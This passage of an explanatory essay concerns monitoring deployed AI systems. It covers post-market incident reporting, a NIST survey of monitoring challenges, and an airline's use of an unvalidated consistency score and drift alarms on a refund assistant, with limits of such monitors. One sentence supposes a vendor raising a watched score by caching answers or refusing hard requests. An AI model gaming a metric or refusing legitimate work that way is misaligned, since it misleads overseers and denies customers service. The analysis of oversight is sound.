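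Since 2 August 2026, providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products have had to monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation. The resulting records could supply outcomes for a validation study, as long as companies also record how many decisions their systems make.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a survey of monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and concluded that validated monitoring methods were only beginning to emerge. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards, often did not know what to monitor, and were unsure what to do when monitoring turned up something odd. The survey sets no requirements. Pan and colleagues describe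 a NIST draft that has evaluators set objectives, build tests for a particular context, measure, and question the evidence. The airline's study would fit this sequence well.

### Using a score before anyone has validated it

The airline can use its stability score before the study is finished. If the policy allows only one answer, a split proves that at least one of the five decisions was wrong, and checking such requests takes little effort. The airline can also act on drift alarms in the meantime. Suppose that a monitor raises 18 false alarms a year and each takes four hours to investigate, for a total of 72 hours. A fault that raised the error rate by five percentage points would cause about 500 wrong decisions a month, so an alarm that revealed it two weeks sooner would prevent over 200 of them. Even a monitor that caught only one such fault a year might be worth the time spent on false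 alarms.

That case depends on the alarm catching faults, and nobody has yet shown that it does. If the fault produces the same wrong decision before and after the monitor takes its baseline, the airline will spend the 72 hours and gain nothing. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms, or take less care over requests that don't trigger one. A vendor that knows a buyer watches a score has a reason to improve it by caching answers or refusing hard requests.

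Cutting random audits to fund the alarms would do the most harm. The airline would lose its only way to find errors that the assistant repeats, along with the data it needs to test whether the alarms work. An unvalidated score can reasonably justify an extra check. Paying refunds without review because the five decisions agreed needs more evidence, since it relies on unanimous decisions being right, and the airline can learn how often they are only by auditing them.
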